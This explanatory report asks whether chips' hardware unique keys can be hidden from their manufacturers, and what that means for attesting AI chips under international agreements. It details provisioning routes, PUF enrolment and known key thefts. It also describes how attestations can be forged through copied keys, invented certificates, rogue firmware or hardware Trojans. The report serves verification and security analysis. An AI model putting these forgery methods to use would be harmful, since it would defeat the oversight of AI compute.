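# Can a chip's hardware unique key be kept secret from its manufacturer, and why it matters for verifying AI hardware

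## What a hardware unique key is and what it proves

A hardware unique key is a secret number unique to each chip. Some chips store it permanently, usually in microscopic fuses, and others regenerate it from their own physical properties each time they start. Phones, microcontrollers and AI processors use these keys to protect stored data. Many also use them to produce attestations, which are signed statements of the chip's identity and the software it is running. Cloud customers already ask for an attestation before they send private data to a rented machine.

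Researchers who work on international AI agreements are also interested in this mechanism. Suppose a state, the Prover, declares that the chips in its AI data centres run only software that both it and a rival have approved. The Verifier, which may be the rival or another body, checks whether this is true. Satellite pictures give the Verifier a rough idea of how big a data centre is, but they don't show what it computes. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the same general-purpose hardware can do many different things. One of the two technical schemes they propose therefore uses security features that leading AI chips already have, including attestation.

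The rival would then believe the declaration because the chips' signatures support it. That works only if nobody can produce the signatures without the chips. A manufacturer that knows the chips' keys can produce the signatures on an ordinary computer, and so can a government that steals the keys from the manufacturer or forces it to hand them over.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Public-key cryptography uses pairs of numbers. The owner generates a private key, which stays secret, and computes from it a public key to share. Computing the public key from the private key is easy, but the reverse is meant to be infeasible. To sign a message, the owner feeds the message and the private key into a signing procedure, which returns another number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If even one character of the message changes, the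 check fails.

The method is useful because the checker never sees the private key. But the check proves only that the signer had that key. A laptop or a clerk with a copy of the key could produce signatures as valid as the chip's.

A public key alone doesn't show who or what it belongs to. A certificate is a statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or thing, signed by a party the checker already trusts. A device certificate is the manufacturer's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. Certificates often form a chain, in which each one certifies the key that signed the one below, up to a root key that the checker holds from the start. AMD issues a device certificate for each physical server processor that supports its confidential computing feature, and IETF's *AMD key distribution service* traces the chain from that certificate through one for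 the product family to AMD's root.

The manufacturer needs only the public key to issue a device certificate, so the private key can stay in the chip. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet engineers' reference document on remote attestation, gives the example of a certificate for a public key whose private counterpart is "only known inside the device's hardware". A Verifier cannot tell from the certificate whether this is true of a given chip.

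### From the hardware unique key to the attestation key

Chips rarely use the hardware unique key directly. *Hardware unique key*, Nordic Semiconductor's guide for programmers of its chips, warns them to use the key only to derive other keys. Derivation is a one-way calculation that combines the hardware unique key with a value that need not be secret, such as a label, to produce a new number that looks random. The same inputs always give the same output, so the chip can recompute its other keys when it needs them instead of storing them.

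One of those numbers can serve as the seed of a key pair for signing. The private key with which a chip signs statements about itself is its attestation key. Written as a formula, with KDF for "key derivation function":

attestation key = KDF(hardware unique key, other inputs)

If the other inputs are public, anyone who learns the hardware unique key and knows how the attestation key is derived from it can compute the attestation key. Someone who has only the attestation key can't work back to the hardware unique key, but doesn't need it to forge attestations. Some designs don't derive one key from the other. Coles's *TF-M builtin keys*, part of the manual for an open-source firmware for Arm chips, lists the hardware unique key and an "initial attestation key" as two separate built-in keys. On a chip that stores them separately, the attestation key must be kept secret as well as the hardware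 unique key.

The key has to be too large to guess. According to Fox, in *Protected Storage service key management*, one of Arm's security specifications requires at least 128 bits of entropy, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally likely values, and restricts access to trusted code and hardware. In the Arm security subsystem that Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE key management* describes, private wiring carries the key from its storage to the encryption circuit. Software can tell the circuit to use the key but cannot read it. During start-up, code that nobody can alter after manufacture derives the attestation key, then disables the hardware unique key so that later software cannot even use it. These measures protect the key from thieves and malicious software once it is in the chip, but they do not protect against the use of a copy made earlier.

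A serial number also differs from chip to chip, but it proves far less. A chip has to disclose its serial number to identify itself, and anyone who has read the number can engrave it on another chip or type it into a false report. A private key never has to leave the chip, which identifies itself by using the key to sign a different message each time. Serial numbers do help with inventory, and *Attestation in the age of AI* (Trusted Computing Group, 2026) suggests that cloud operators let customers check them to confirm that their work is running on the machine they were promised. But when a serial number arrives in a message from a distant data centre, the main reason to believe it is the signature on the message.

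### One attestation, step by step

NVIDIA's H100 AI processor is a good example because outsiders have reverse-engineered its attestation. NVIDIA publishes little about the chip's security hardware, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the system by intercepting exchanges between the chip and its driver and comparing them with patents. They could extract the certificates and reports, but had to infer some of what happens inside the chip. Their account is still current, since NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the procedure for a single chip of the later Blackwell generation as identical.

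During manufacture, the H100 receives a secret in its fuses, called the Device Identity Key, along with a certificate for the matching public key. The Device Identity Key is the H100's hardware unique key, as this report uses the term.

1. The Verifier generates a fresh random number, which engineers call a nonce, and sends it to the chip. NVIDIA's GB200 switch systems, which use the same family of protocol, accept one of 256 bits, according to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*.
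2. The chip measures its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the code, and any change to the code gives a different fingerprint. The chip does this largely while starting up. It also mixes certain measurements with the fused secret to derive its attestation key, and signs a certificate for that key with the Device Identity Key.
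3. The chip assembles a report that contains 64 measurement records, adds the nonce and signs the whole with the attestation key.
4. The Verifier checks the signature against the public attestation key and makes sure that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The Verifier follows the certificates upwards. The Device Identity Key signed the certificate for the attestation key, an NVIDIA provisioning authority signed the one for the Device Identity Key, and two more lead to NVIDIA's root, which makes five in all. The Verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate and asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the others.
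6. The Verifier compares the measurements with a list of known-good values for that version of the firmware. NVIDIA supplies the list.

(NVIDIA's own checking program goes through the certificates before it asks for the report. The order makes no difference to the result.)

Without the nonce, a Prover could record one good report and resend it for years. The nonce shows the Verifier that the signature is new, but the measurements may still be old. Birkholz and colleagues note that a nonce shows when the chip signed its claims, not when it collected them. A Verifier concerned about changes after start-up needs to know what the chip measures later and how often.

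If every step succeeds, the Verifier has confirmed that something with a certified attestation key signed this list of fingerprints after the Verifier requested it. Concluding that a genuine H100 is running this firmware also requires assuming that the key exists only in that chip and that the chip measures its firmware correctly.

The Verifier also wants to know about the AI program, but the H100's report covers only the chip's firmware and configuration. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a second signed report from the server's central processor about the virtual machine in which the program runs. Intel makes the central processor in the system tested, so the Verifier depends on keys from both Intel and NVIDIA. A fingerprint is also of little use until someone has examined the code it was computed from. A cloud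 customer can accept NVIDIA's list of good fingerprints, but a rival state would probably insist on reading the source code and computing the fingerprints itself.

MIT's lecture notes *Hardware Trust* describe much the same procedure and state its assumptions openly. They place the manufacturer's keys and the hardware under "unconditional trust", and consider only an adversary who loads the wrong software but cannot tamper with the chip or extract its key. Those assumptions may be reasonable for a company renting machines, but a state checking a rival has less reason to accept them, particularly if the rival has influence over the firm that made the chips.

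### The firms that handle a chip

"The manufacturer" is shorthand for a row of companies. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on supply chains for secure hardware, follows a chip from design to delivery and reckons that the packaging, testing and other steps after fabrication may give as many as 10 different parties access to it. NVIDIA designs its processors and has others build them. In its sustainability report for fiscal 2025, NVIDIA named TSMC, Foxconn, Wistron, Amkor and SPIL as partners for its manufacturing in the United States. Among its direct customers NVIDIA's *Business*, a section of its annual report, lists equipment makers, system integrators and distributors. Put in order, the firms are roughly these:

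| Stage | Who does it | What passes through their hands |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer (NVIDIA), often with circuit blocks licensed from firms such as Synopsys, Cadence or Rambus | The description of every circuit, including those that hold and use the key |
| Fabrication | The foundry (TSMC) | The layout files and the silicon wafers |
| Testing | A test house, or the foundry or packager | Chips under power, sometimes before their protections are on |
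| Packaging | The packager (Amkor, SPIL) | Bare chips, then finished parts |
| Provisioning | A key-loading site, which may belong to any of the firms above | The key itself or only its public half, and the device certificate |
| Assembly | Makers of boards and servers (Foxconn, Wistron) | Finished parts and the firmware installed on them |
| Delivery | Distributors, system integrators, cloud companies | Complete machines |

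Provisioning is the step at which a chip receives or creates its key and the manufacturer issues the matching certificate. It has no fixed place in this order, since a firm can load keys during testing, after packaging or later. One company can also cover several rows. Flashbots notes that Intel designs and fabricates its own secure processors and runs the service that checks their attestations.

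Dividing the work among several firms has mixed effects for a Verifier. It creates more places from which a key could leak, but a firm that only packages chips may never handle a key. The firms also answer to different governments, since, as Harack and colleagues stress, the supply network for advanced chips spans several countries. The Prover may therefore have power over the key-loading site but none over the foundry, or the other way round.

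### Known to whom?

In the documentation for its GB200 switch systems, NVIDIA states that the private identity keys are "only known to and accessible by the attesting entities themselves", meaning the security components that do the signing. This could be true, since according to MIT's notes a manufacturer can build and certify a chip without knowing its private key. But the notes add that the manufacturer may choose to keep a copy, and a buyer would see the same valid certificate either way.

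Practice also differs between products. The equipment maker Digi tells its customers that NXP, which supplies the processors, writes a hardware unique key into each one before sale. STMicroelectronics ships one of its processor lines without a root key and leaves the customer to choose and write it. STMicroelectronics may then not know the key, but the customer does, which gives a Verifier little assurance if the customer is the Prover.

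For any particular chip, a Verifier has to ask who knows the hardware unique key, when they learned it, and how. The same questions apply to the attestation key if the chip stores it separately. Hearing that a key "is secret" does not help much without those answers. The person who knows it might be an engineer at the key-loading site or an official who can order that engineer to disclose it. A copy made at provisioning works for as long as the Verifier accepts the key, and even if nobody knew the key when the chip left the factory, someone could still learn it when the chip goes back for repair. A firm that only records the key while loading it also poses a different problem from one that alters the circuits so that the chip leaks the key.

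## How a secret key gets into a chip, and who could copy it

Suppose first that the manufacturer doesn't tamper with the chip. It builds every circuit as specified and loads the right software, but it will keep a copy of any key that passes through its machines. Cryptographers call such a manufacturer semi-honest, or "honest but curious". Whether it gets the key depends mostly on how the key got into the chip. A factory machine can generate the key and write it into the chip's fuses, the chip can generate the key and write the fuses itself, or the chip can store no key and regenerate one at each start from irregularities in its silicon.

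### A key from outside

A fuse is a tiny link in the chip's circuitry. A strong enough current changes it permanently, so each fuse holds one bit that nobody can reset. A factory that loads keys from outside goes through roughly these steps:

1. A computer at the key-loading site generates a random number. Careful firms use a hardware security module, a sealed computer built to guard keys.
2. If the number is a private signing key, the computer works out the public half and obtains a device certificate for it.
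3. Test equipment sends the number into the chip, which burns it into the fuses.
4. The equipment burns one more fuse to close the test connection, so that nobody can read the key back.
5. The site deletes its copy.

The chip works just as well if the site skips the last step. *Secure Boot and Remote Attestation in the Sanctum Processor* (Lebedev, Hogan and Devadas, 2018) describes this as the general practice and points out that even a correctly built processor may therefore have had its key exposed at production.

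Anyone who runs the computer that generates the key can copy it, and so can anyone who controls the test equipment or the cable between the two. Encrypting the key on its way into the chip would help, but this is often impossible because the chip doesn't yet have a key to decrypt it with (Richardson, 2024, *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*).

Factories have practical reasons to generate keys outside the chip. They can analyse the keys' randomness more easily there, and they can prepare keys and certificates in advance, so the assembly line doesn't have to wait for the office that signs certificates. A factory that generates each key just before loading it, and never stores it, gives a thief far less time to steal it. But then the line has to wait again, and as Richardson observes, most of the advantage is lost. The cheaper way to run the line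 therefore leaves a file of private keys on a factory computer for a while.

To leave no copy of the key, the site must erase it from every machine that handled it, including logs and backups, before anyone copies it. The site must also be unable to generate the same key again. If its computer calculated a million keys from one master seed, the deleted keys can be recalculated as long as the seed survives.

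In one variant, two companies hold the secret by design. The chip maker loads a random seed, typically of at least 256 bits, into the chip and sends a copy to the company that builds the finished device. Guarded couriers carry the seeds in batches. The chip and the device company, which may be in a different country, then run the same calculation on the seed and get the same key pair. The device company certifies the public key and is supposed to destroy the private one. Richardson adds that in some cases the seed comes from a physical unclonable function, or PUF, a circuit that derives a number from irregularities in the silicon. So a chip having a PUF doesn't by itself show that nobody outside has the number.

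### A key the chip generates

A chip with its own random number generator can avoid this traffic. A common design uses ring oscillators. Each is a loop of logic gates that inverts its output and feeds it back as input, so it flips between 0 and 1 many millions of times a second. The timing of the flips varies slightly and unpredictably, so a circuit that samples the loop at intervals gets nearly random bits.

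One oscillator loop per bit is not enough for the output to pass statistical tests of randomness. Lebedev and colleagues built such a generator on a reprogrammable chip and ran a standard set of 114 tests on a gigabyte of its output. The output passed 15 tests with one oscillator per bit, 108 with seven combined, and all 114 with nine.

The chip draws a number from the generator, writes it into its fuses and computes the key pair from it. It sends out only the public key. The factory obtains a certificate for that key and loads the certificate into the chip. The chip then sets a flag or burns a fuse so that it will never generate another identity.

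No factory machine handles the private key on this route, but a curious manufacturer still has some openings. The software that runs during provisioning comes from the manufacturer, and if it printed the key to a test log, the factory would have it. A debugging connection that stays open until a later step might let someone read the fuses. The generator may also be weaker than it looks: Richardson cites a successful attack on keys that devices had generated for themselves without enough randomness. (A manufacturer could rig the generator on purpose, but then it would no longer be semi-honest.)

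For no copy to exist, the generator must have been unpredictable to everyone, the provisioning software must have kept the number inside the chip, and nobody can have read the fuses before or after the chip locked them. The manufacturer no longer has to delete anything, but most of the conditions now concern the inside of the chip, which an outsider can't easily inspect.

### A key regenerated at each start

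A key stored in fuses remains when the power is off, so someone who takes the chip to a laboratory can spend as long as they like looking for it, whereas a PUF key exists only while the chip is running. Sanctum, an academic processor from MIT, is a good example of how to generate a PUF key, because its designers published the circuit, the code and the measurements.

Sanctum's PUF is a row of paired ring oscillators. The two in each pair have the same design, but small manufacturing variations make one slightly faster. When the chip starts, it runs all the oscillators for a few microseconds and counts their oscillations. The faster oscillator in each pair determines one bit, and the size of the gap between the two counts indicates how reliable that bit is. Nobody chooses the resulting pattern of bits, and it differs from chip to chip even though the design is the same. Lebedev and colleagues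 compared 512 such bits on four identical boards and found that 51 agreed on all four, compared with the 64 expected by chance.

When two oscillators run at nearly the same speed, noise can change which one measures as faster from one reading to the next. A single wrong bit would produce a completely different key pair that would not match the manufacturer's certificate. To correct such errors, the chip needs stored information about the original reading, which engineers call helper data. The chip keeps this data in ordinary memory, where anyone can read it, so it must not reveal the key.

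The chip creates the helper data once, at the factory, in a step called enrolment. In Sanctum it works like this. The chip's random number generator produces a 128-bit secret, *s*. The chip reads its PUF and gets a longer string of bits, *e*, of 256 or 512 bits depending on the version. It also has a fixed public table of random bits, *A*, with one row for each PUF bit and 128 columns. It then computes

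b = A·s + e

where all the arithmetic is on single bits, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The helper data are *A* and *b*. The chip hashes *s* and uses the result to generate its key pair, releases the public key for the manufacturer to certify, and erases *s* and the private key.

A two-bit example shows why this hides the secret. Let *s* be the bits 1 and 0. Suppose the first row of the table selects both bits, which add to 1, and the PUF bit for that row is 1. The chip publishes 1 + 1 = 0. The second row selects only the second bit, which is 0, and its PUF bit is 0, so the chip publishes 0 again. An outsider sees two zeros, which fit every possible value of *s*. The chip reads its PUF again, subtracts the PUF bits, and solves the two remaining equations to recover 1 and 0. At full size, the protection relies on learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard.

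At every later start, the chip recovers the secret as follows:

1. It reads the PUF again and notes how wide the gap is in each pair.
2. It discards the doubtful bits and picks 128 of the reliable ones, with the matching rows of the table.
3. It solves the 128 equations for *s*. About 71% of the time the rows it picked have no unique solution and it has to pick others, so it needs around 3.5 attempts on average.
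4. It checks the answer by recomputing *b* and comparing the result with the stored copy. If they differ widely, it reads the PUF again.
5. It regenerates the key pair from *s*, signs the software it is about to start, erases the private key and disables the PUF until the next reset.

The gaps make this practical. Someone without the chip can't tell which equations to trust, but the chip measures the gaps afresh each time and never has to store them. In 1,024 readings over several hours, only about 1% of the pairs proved unreliable, and the 90% with the widest gaps produced no errors. But the board was at room temperature, and Lebedev and colleagues did not test the effect of heat or changes in voltage. They cite earlier work that recommends 450 pairs for a 128-bit secret in the conditions found in cars. An AI processor under load runs much hotter than room temperature, so its designers would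 need their own measurements.

### What Sanctum keeps from its manufacturer

A PUF key is most exposed during enrolment. In simpler schemes, the factory reads the chip's fingerprint and stores it on a server to identify the chip later. The server's owner then has a copy of the secret, just as if the factory had generated it.

Sanctum's designers wanted to prevent this. They assume that the manufacturer builds the processor and the PUF to the design, installs the correct start-up code and adds no back doors, but may run the key procedure repeatedly with different inputs to see what it can learn. Repetition is dangerous because each enrolment publishes another set of equations that contain nearly the same *e*. The start-up code therefore enrols only once. It checks that a particular fuse is intact, waits until somebody burns it, and then generates the secret. On every later start, it finds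 the fuse burnt and only recovers the same secret. In the prototype, the manufacturer burns the fuse through a debugging port, because the reprogrammable chip that Lebedev and colleagues used doesn't let the start-up code burn it.

If the assumptions hold, the manufacturer has only the public key and the helper data. It can't load the same private key into two machines. It also can't reveal a chip's private key years after selling it, because it has no file of keys for a government to seize.

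For no copy of the key to exist here, the PUF readings must never have left the chip, the helper data must not reveal them, the chip must have enrolled only once, and the secret *s* must have been unpredictable. In Sanctum, the secret comes from the random number generator, and the PUF stores it without fuses. Someone who could predict the generator's output would therefore have the key, however good the PUF was.

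An inspector would have little code to read. The permanent start-up program takes about 75 kilobytes. In another version, the permanent part takes 1.5 kilobytes and only loads the rest from ordinary memory and checks its fingerprint, though the inspector would still have to read the rest. But reading the published program doesn't show that a finished chip contains it.

### Two chips with one fingerprint

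A newer method from MIT removes the server in a different way. *Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure* (MIT News, 2026) describes how Lee, Chandrakasan, Han and others made two chips that share a fingerprint, so each can authenticate the other directly.

Factories make many chips side by side on one wafer and then cut them apart. The MIT team placed two pairs of transistors on the line between two neighbouring chips and joined the pairs with metal. Before cutting, the researchers shone an LED on the circuit to apply a high voltage to the transistors until one broke down. Random manufacturing differences determine which one breaks first, and the metal links make the breakdown the same on both sides of the line. The cut then leaves one pair on each chip. In the prototype, the two chips' fingerprints matched with more than 98% reliability.

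The team has small medical devices in mind, such as a sensor pill and the patch that receives its signals. A Verifier might use the same arrangement by keeping one chip and leaving its twin in the Prover's data centre, with no list of secrets stored on a server. But the shared secret is created inside the foundry, while the two chips are still one piece of silicon, so a foundry that measured the transistors before cutting would have a third copy. Han describes creating shared keys "in trusted semiconductor foundries", and Lee says the team wanted to complete this step before the chip enters the supply chain, where nobody knows what may happen to it. The method protects the pair from everyone who handles the chips after the foundry, but relies completely on the foundry not to copy the secret.

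### What makers say about their own chips

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature that runs private code in protected areas of a processor and attests to that code, uses two root keys, which Intel handles differently. According to the *Key Derivation* chapter of a guide to confidential computing, an offline Intel facility generates the root provisioning key in a hardware security module. Intel stores the key in the processor's fuses and keeps a copy in its database. When a processor requests a certificate, Intel uses its stored copy to derive the same key as the processor and confirm that the request comes from a genuine chip. The guide is not Intel's own, but its account is consistent with that of Lebedev and colleagues, who write that SGX attests with keys the manufacturer provisions directly.

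The other is the root seal key, which Intel says it doesn't keep. On a support page last reviewed in July 2024, Intel says it generates these keys at random, burns them into the fuses and then "removes all traces of the key from its systems". According to the guide, however, the processor generates the root seal key internally, in which case there should be no traces to remove. Intel may have worded its page loosely, but the page is better evidence of Intel's practice than the guide, and it implies that the key was on Intel's machines for some time.

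A customer, essencejay, asked on Intel's forum how the company ensures that the root seal key stays private. Intel's support staff repeated that the company removes the key from its systems, and the thread ended there. Independent analysis can't do much more to verify this. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, draws on Intel's papers and manuals, a conference tutorial and two patents, and documents like these can't show what is left on a factory's computers.

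Apple makes a stronger claim, and its wording has changed over time. Each Apple device has a key called the UID in the Secure Enclave, the part of the chip that protects secrets. The iPhone Wiki's *UID key*, a page written by enthusiasts, quotes an older assurance that the UID "is not recorded by Apple or any of its suppliers". The same page reports that on chips before the A9 generation the key came from outside the chip, so somebody had it, at least briefly. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, every chip starting with the A9 generates the UID with its own random number generator, and software running entirely inside the Secure Enclave writes it to the fuses. Apple therefore says the UID "isn't available for access or storage by Apple or any of its suppliers". Apple (2026) uses the same words in the January edition of its security guide.

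The UID mainly protects stored data. For attestation, the Secure Enclave generates another key, the Silicon Identity Key. According to Apple's *Attestation process security*, the factory collects only the public half of this key, and Apple's servers issue a certificate for it. Apple's chips also carry a group key that is the same on every chip of a given model. The chips can't each have generated that key themselves, so a person or machine outside the chip must have supplied it.

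Less information is public about AI processors. NVIDIA's H100 stores its identity key in fuses, but a key stored there can come from outside the chip or from the chip's own generator. A Verifier can't determine which of the two happened, or whether anyone deleted a copy, from NVIDIA's assurance about the private keys in its later GB200 switch systems.

AMD's chip endorsement keys change with the firmware version. If AMD can certify the key for firmware it released after the chip left the factory, without receiving data from the chip, then it either stored a long list of public keys in advance or can compute the private keys itself.

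DICE, a standard for deriving a chip's keys at startup, begins from a number called the unique device secret. Caliptra and OpenTitan, two open-source designs for a chip's security block, use a similar secret, and Caliptra also lets the owner add randomness later. Anyone can read these designs to see how the block handles its secret once it is in the chip. But the term "unique device secret" doesn't specify where the secret came from, and the chip's manufacturer still provisions it.

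| Key | Route | Who could have a copy | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX root provisioning key | Outside, then fuses | Intel, which keeps one on purpose | Hardly necessary, since Intel needs its copy |
| Intel SGX root seal key | Fuses; accounts differ on where the key originates | Anyone who copied it before Intel deleted it | No |
| Apple UID before the A9 | Outside, then fuses | Whoever loaded it | No |
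| Apple UID since the A9 | Chip's own generator, then fuses | Nobody, if the Secure Enclave works as Apple describes | Not from Apple's description alone |
| NVIDIA identity key | Fuses; origin unclear | The key-loading site, if the key came from outside | No |
| AMD chip endorsement key | Derived in the chip, changes with firmware | AMD, if it can compute new keys without the chip | Partly, by asking for a certificate for newer firmware |
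| Unique device secret (DICE, Caliptra, OpenTitan) | Depends on the chip maker | Depends on the chip maker | The open designs, yes; the provisioning, no |
| Sanctum device key | Chip's own generator, stored with a PUF | Nobody, if the manufacturer is semi-honest | The design, yes; a finished chip, no |
| MIT twin fingerprint | PUF shared by two chips | The twin, and a foundry that measured it | No |

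### Not retained, never left, could not have been learned

Makers describe all of these keys as secret, but they mean different things by it. Intel says the root seal key is "not retained", which means that the company had the key, or could have had it, and then deleted it. That may well be true, but nobody can prove that no copy exists, and an auditor who inspects the machines today learns little about what a technician copied years ago. The practice is also easy to reverse. A government could order the factory to start keeping keys, and the new chips would look and behave exactly like the earlier ones.

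Apple claims that in chips since the A9, the UID has never left the chip. A government that wanted copies would have to get the provisioning software or the circuits changed, which would take more people and more time and leave evidence that an inspector could find. The claim is also easier to investigate, because it concerns a design and a program that an outsider with access could read. Apple's phrase "isn't available" sounds stronger, but the process Apple describes only keeps the key inside the chip, and somebody outside might still be able to work out what it is.

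The claim that a key "could not have been learned" would rule that out too. It means that nobody could have predicted the generator's output, read the fuses or the PUF through a forgotten test connection, or calculated the secret from the helper data. Sanctum's designers come closest to arguing for this, but only against a semi-honest manufacturer, because they assume that the PUF, the generator and the start-up code in the finished chip match the design. A manufacturer that rigged the generator could know every key in advance, even if no key ever left a chip.

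## What a manufacturer can forge with the key, and without it

A manufacturer with a copy of a chip's hardware unique key can derive the attestation key exactly as the chip does. It also needs the chip's certificates, which the chip sends to anyone who asks for an attestation. When the Verifier sends a nonce, the manufacturer puts it in a report with the fingerprints of the approved software and signs the report with the attestation key. The report passes every check, even if the chip is switched off or running other software.

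A forger with a copy of an H100's Device Identity Key doesn't need to derive the chip's attestation key. They can generate a new one on a laptop and certify it with the Device Identity Key. The chip's real attestation key changes with some firmware updates, so the Verifier wouldn't reject a key just because it was unfamiliar.

A forger can also imitate the whole chip with a program that answers requests over the network as the chip would. A cheating Prover would probably want this most, because one server could answer for thousands of chips while the real ones, cut off from the Verifier, trained a model that the agreement forbids. The forger needs a copy of each imitated chip's key.

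Chips also "seal" data by encrypting it with a key derived from the hardware unique key, so that only the same chip can read it later. Anyone with a copy of the hardware unique key can derive the same sealing key and read the data. Flashbots warns that a user who has accepted a forged attestation may also encrypt messages to what looks like a protected program when the adversary has the decryption key. A Verifier that sent confidential test questions to an AI model in the Prover's data centre could make this mistake.

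Once the Verifier learns that the key has been copied, it can stop further forgeries by refusing the key. But the adversary keeps whatever it has already read, and it can also read sealed files it saved years ago.

### Copied keys in practice

Governments have sometimes arranged openly to keep a copy of the key. On April 16, 1993, the White House announced a voluntary programme built around Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones. According to ACM (1994), the American computing society, the government would hold the chips' secret keys in escrow and release them to police who had legal authorisation. According to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, Mykotronx designed the chip and VLSI Technology made it. The chips were then programmed in a secure vault, each with a serial number, N, and a secret unit key, U, which was its hardware unique key.

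For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key, K. The chip then sent an extra block of data along with the encrypted conversation:

access field = E(F; E(U; K), N)

Here E(F; ...) means "encrypted with the key F", and F was a family key common to all the chips. An investigator who had recorded the call decrypted the field with F to read the serial number, obtained the matching unit key from escrow, and used it to recover K, which decrypted the conversation. The scheme split each unit key into two components, and NIST specified that these go to two separate "escrow agents".

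Nobody is known to have stolen the escrowed keys. But the same government held both halves of each key, so splitting the keys gave a foreign user little protection. Outsiders also couldn't examine the scheme properly, because NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) left the encryption algorithm and the method of making the access field classified. Clipper was defunct by 1996, though NIST didn't withdraw the standard until 2015.

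Millions of employees logged in to their companies' systems with SecurID tokens made by the security company RSA. Each token computed a new code about once a minute from a clock and a secret number called a seed. RSA kept copies of the seeds because its customers needed them on their servers to check the codes. In March 2011, RSA disclosed that intruders had taken information about SecurID from its network. It was vague about what they took, but former executives later confirmed that it was the seeds. With a token's seed, any computer could produce the token's codes, although an attacker still needed the owner's user name and PIN. In June 2011, RSA acknowledged that attackers had used the stolen information against the American arms maker Lockheed Martin, and it offered customers replacement tokens.

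The extent of the theft from Gemalto, a large maker of SIM cards, is disputed. A SIM card contains a secret key, and the telephone company has the same one. Anyone with a copy can decrypt calls picked up by radio and imitate the card. In February 2015, The Intercept reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that British and American intelligence agencies had obtained such keys in bulk around 2010, largely by intercepting the files that card makers sent to telephone companies. Gemalto investigated and concluded that the agencies probably had broken in, but had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. No general recall of SIM cards followed. If The Intercept was right, the agencies didn't need to enter the factory, because the keys were more exposed on the way to the customer. The shared seeds that Richardson describes are also exposed in transit,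 because couriers carry them from chip maker to device company.

In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted an attestation key from a finished Intel server processor that used SGX, in an attack they named WireTap. They needed physical access and less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the key allows an attacker to "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without SGX's protection. They tried this on Phala and Secret, two blockchain networks that use SGX to keep contract data private. According to SecurityWeek, the forged attestations got them the encryption keys, which let them read contract data across the network.

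Later that month, the same group extended the attack to newer servers, including ones with TDX, Intel's feature for protecting whole virtual machines. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes taking keys from machines that had Intel's "fully trusted" status. The researchers used a stolen key to certify attestation keys of their own, and could then sign any report they liked on any processor. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

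The attack also defeated NVIDIA's attestation, although nobody extracted an NVIDIA key. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine report from an NVIDIA chip in another computer as if it were their own, and ran AI workloads without protection. The central processor's report would normally give a Verifier some assurance about the rest of the machine, but they could forge that report. A Verifier that depends on keys from both Intel and NVIDIA can therefore lose its assurance even if only Intel's keys leak.

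Intel repeated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. On AMD's processors, the researchers had extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, not AMD's own attestation key. CyberInsider reported that NVIDIA also acknowledged the findings. Intel can't repair the processors already sold because, as it indicated to the researchers, an update can't change the part of the chip at fault. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

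Intel's position makes sense if the customer trusts the company that runs the data centre. In its reply to WireTap, Intel (2025) advised customers to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Chuang and colleagues write that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". A Verifier can't follow that advice, because the Prover owns the data centre. Even if a manufacturer's assurance about provisioning is true, it would not show that a key is still secret, because these keys leaked after the chips had left the factory.

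### Forging without a copy

A manufacturer that knows none of its chips' keys can still fake a chip that doesn't exist. It generates a key pair on an ordinary computer, signs a device certificate for the public key, and answers the Verifier's challenges with the private key. The certificate chains to the right root because the manufacturer's own authority signed it. Flashbots considers fake certificates and copied keys the two most obvious holes in today's attestation systems.

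Certifying invented chips may well be easier than copying the keys of real ones. To copy keys, a forger needs a separate one for each chip and usually has to get it at the factory. A forger with the manufacturer's certificate-signing key can invent as many chips as it likes, years after the real ones were sold, even if every genuine chip has a PUF. A government that wanted this power would have to seize or steal only that one key, or order the company to use it.

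The manufacturer can also revoke the certificates of genuine chips, which would make an honest Prover's data centre start failing its checks.

The manufacturer could also forge reports through the chip's firmware. A chip that accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer keeps out other people's malicious code, but the manufacturer can sign whatever it wants. It could sign a version that reports the approved AI program while a different one runs, or a version that signs any message it receives. If the new firmware starts before the chip has disabled its hardware unique key, the firmware may be able to use that key, and on a badly designed chip it could read the key and send it out.

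Measurement limits this, because the report would show an unfamiliar fingerprint for the rogue version. But a Verifier that uses NVIDIA's list of good fingerprints will accept anything NVIDIA adds to the list. To make its own list, the Verifier has to read the code, which isn't always possible. Flashbots points out that the public can't audit Intel's microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor on which SGX and TDX depend.

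The manufacturer can also build a chip that signs false reports. A hardware Trojan could make the chip record the fingerprint of the approved firmware whatever firmware it actually loads. The signature would be genuine, and the key would stay in the chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) describes two opportunities to insert such a Trojan. The designer of a circuit block can include a function that the specification doesn't mention, and the manufacturer can change the design during fabrication. Flashbots also describes Trojans that only weaken the chip's defences, so that someone else can extract the key later. Other Trojans can make the key itself predictable. All of these are difficult to find in a finished chip.

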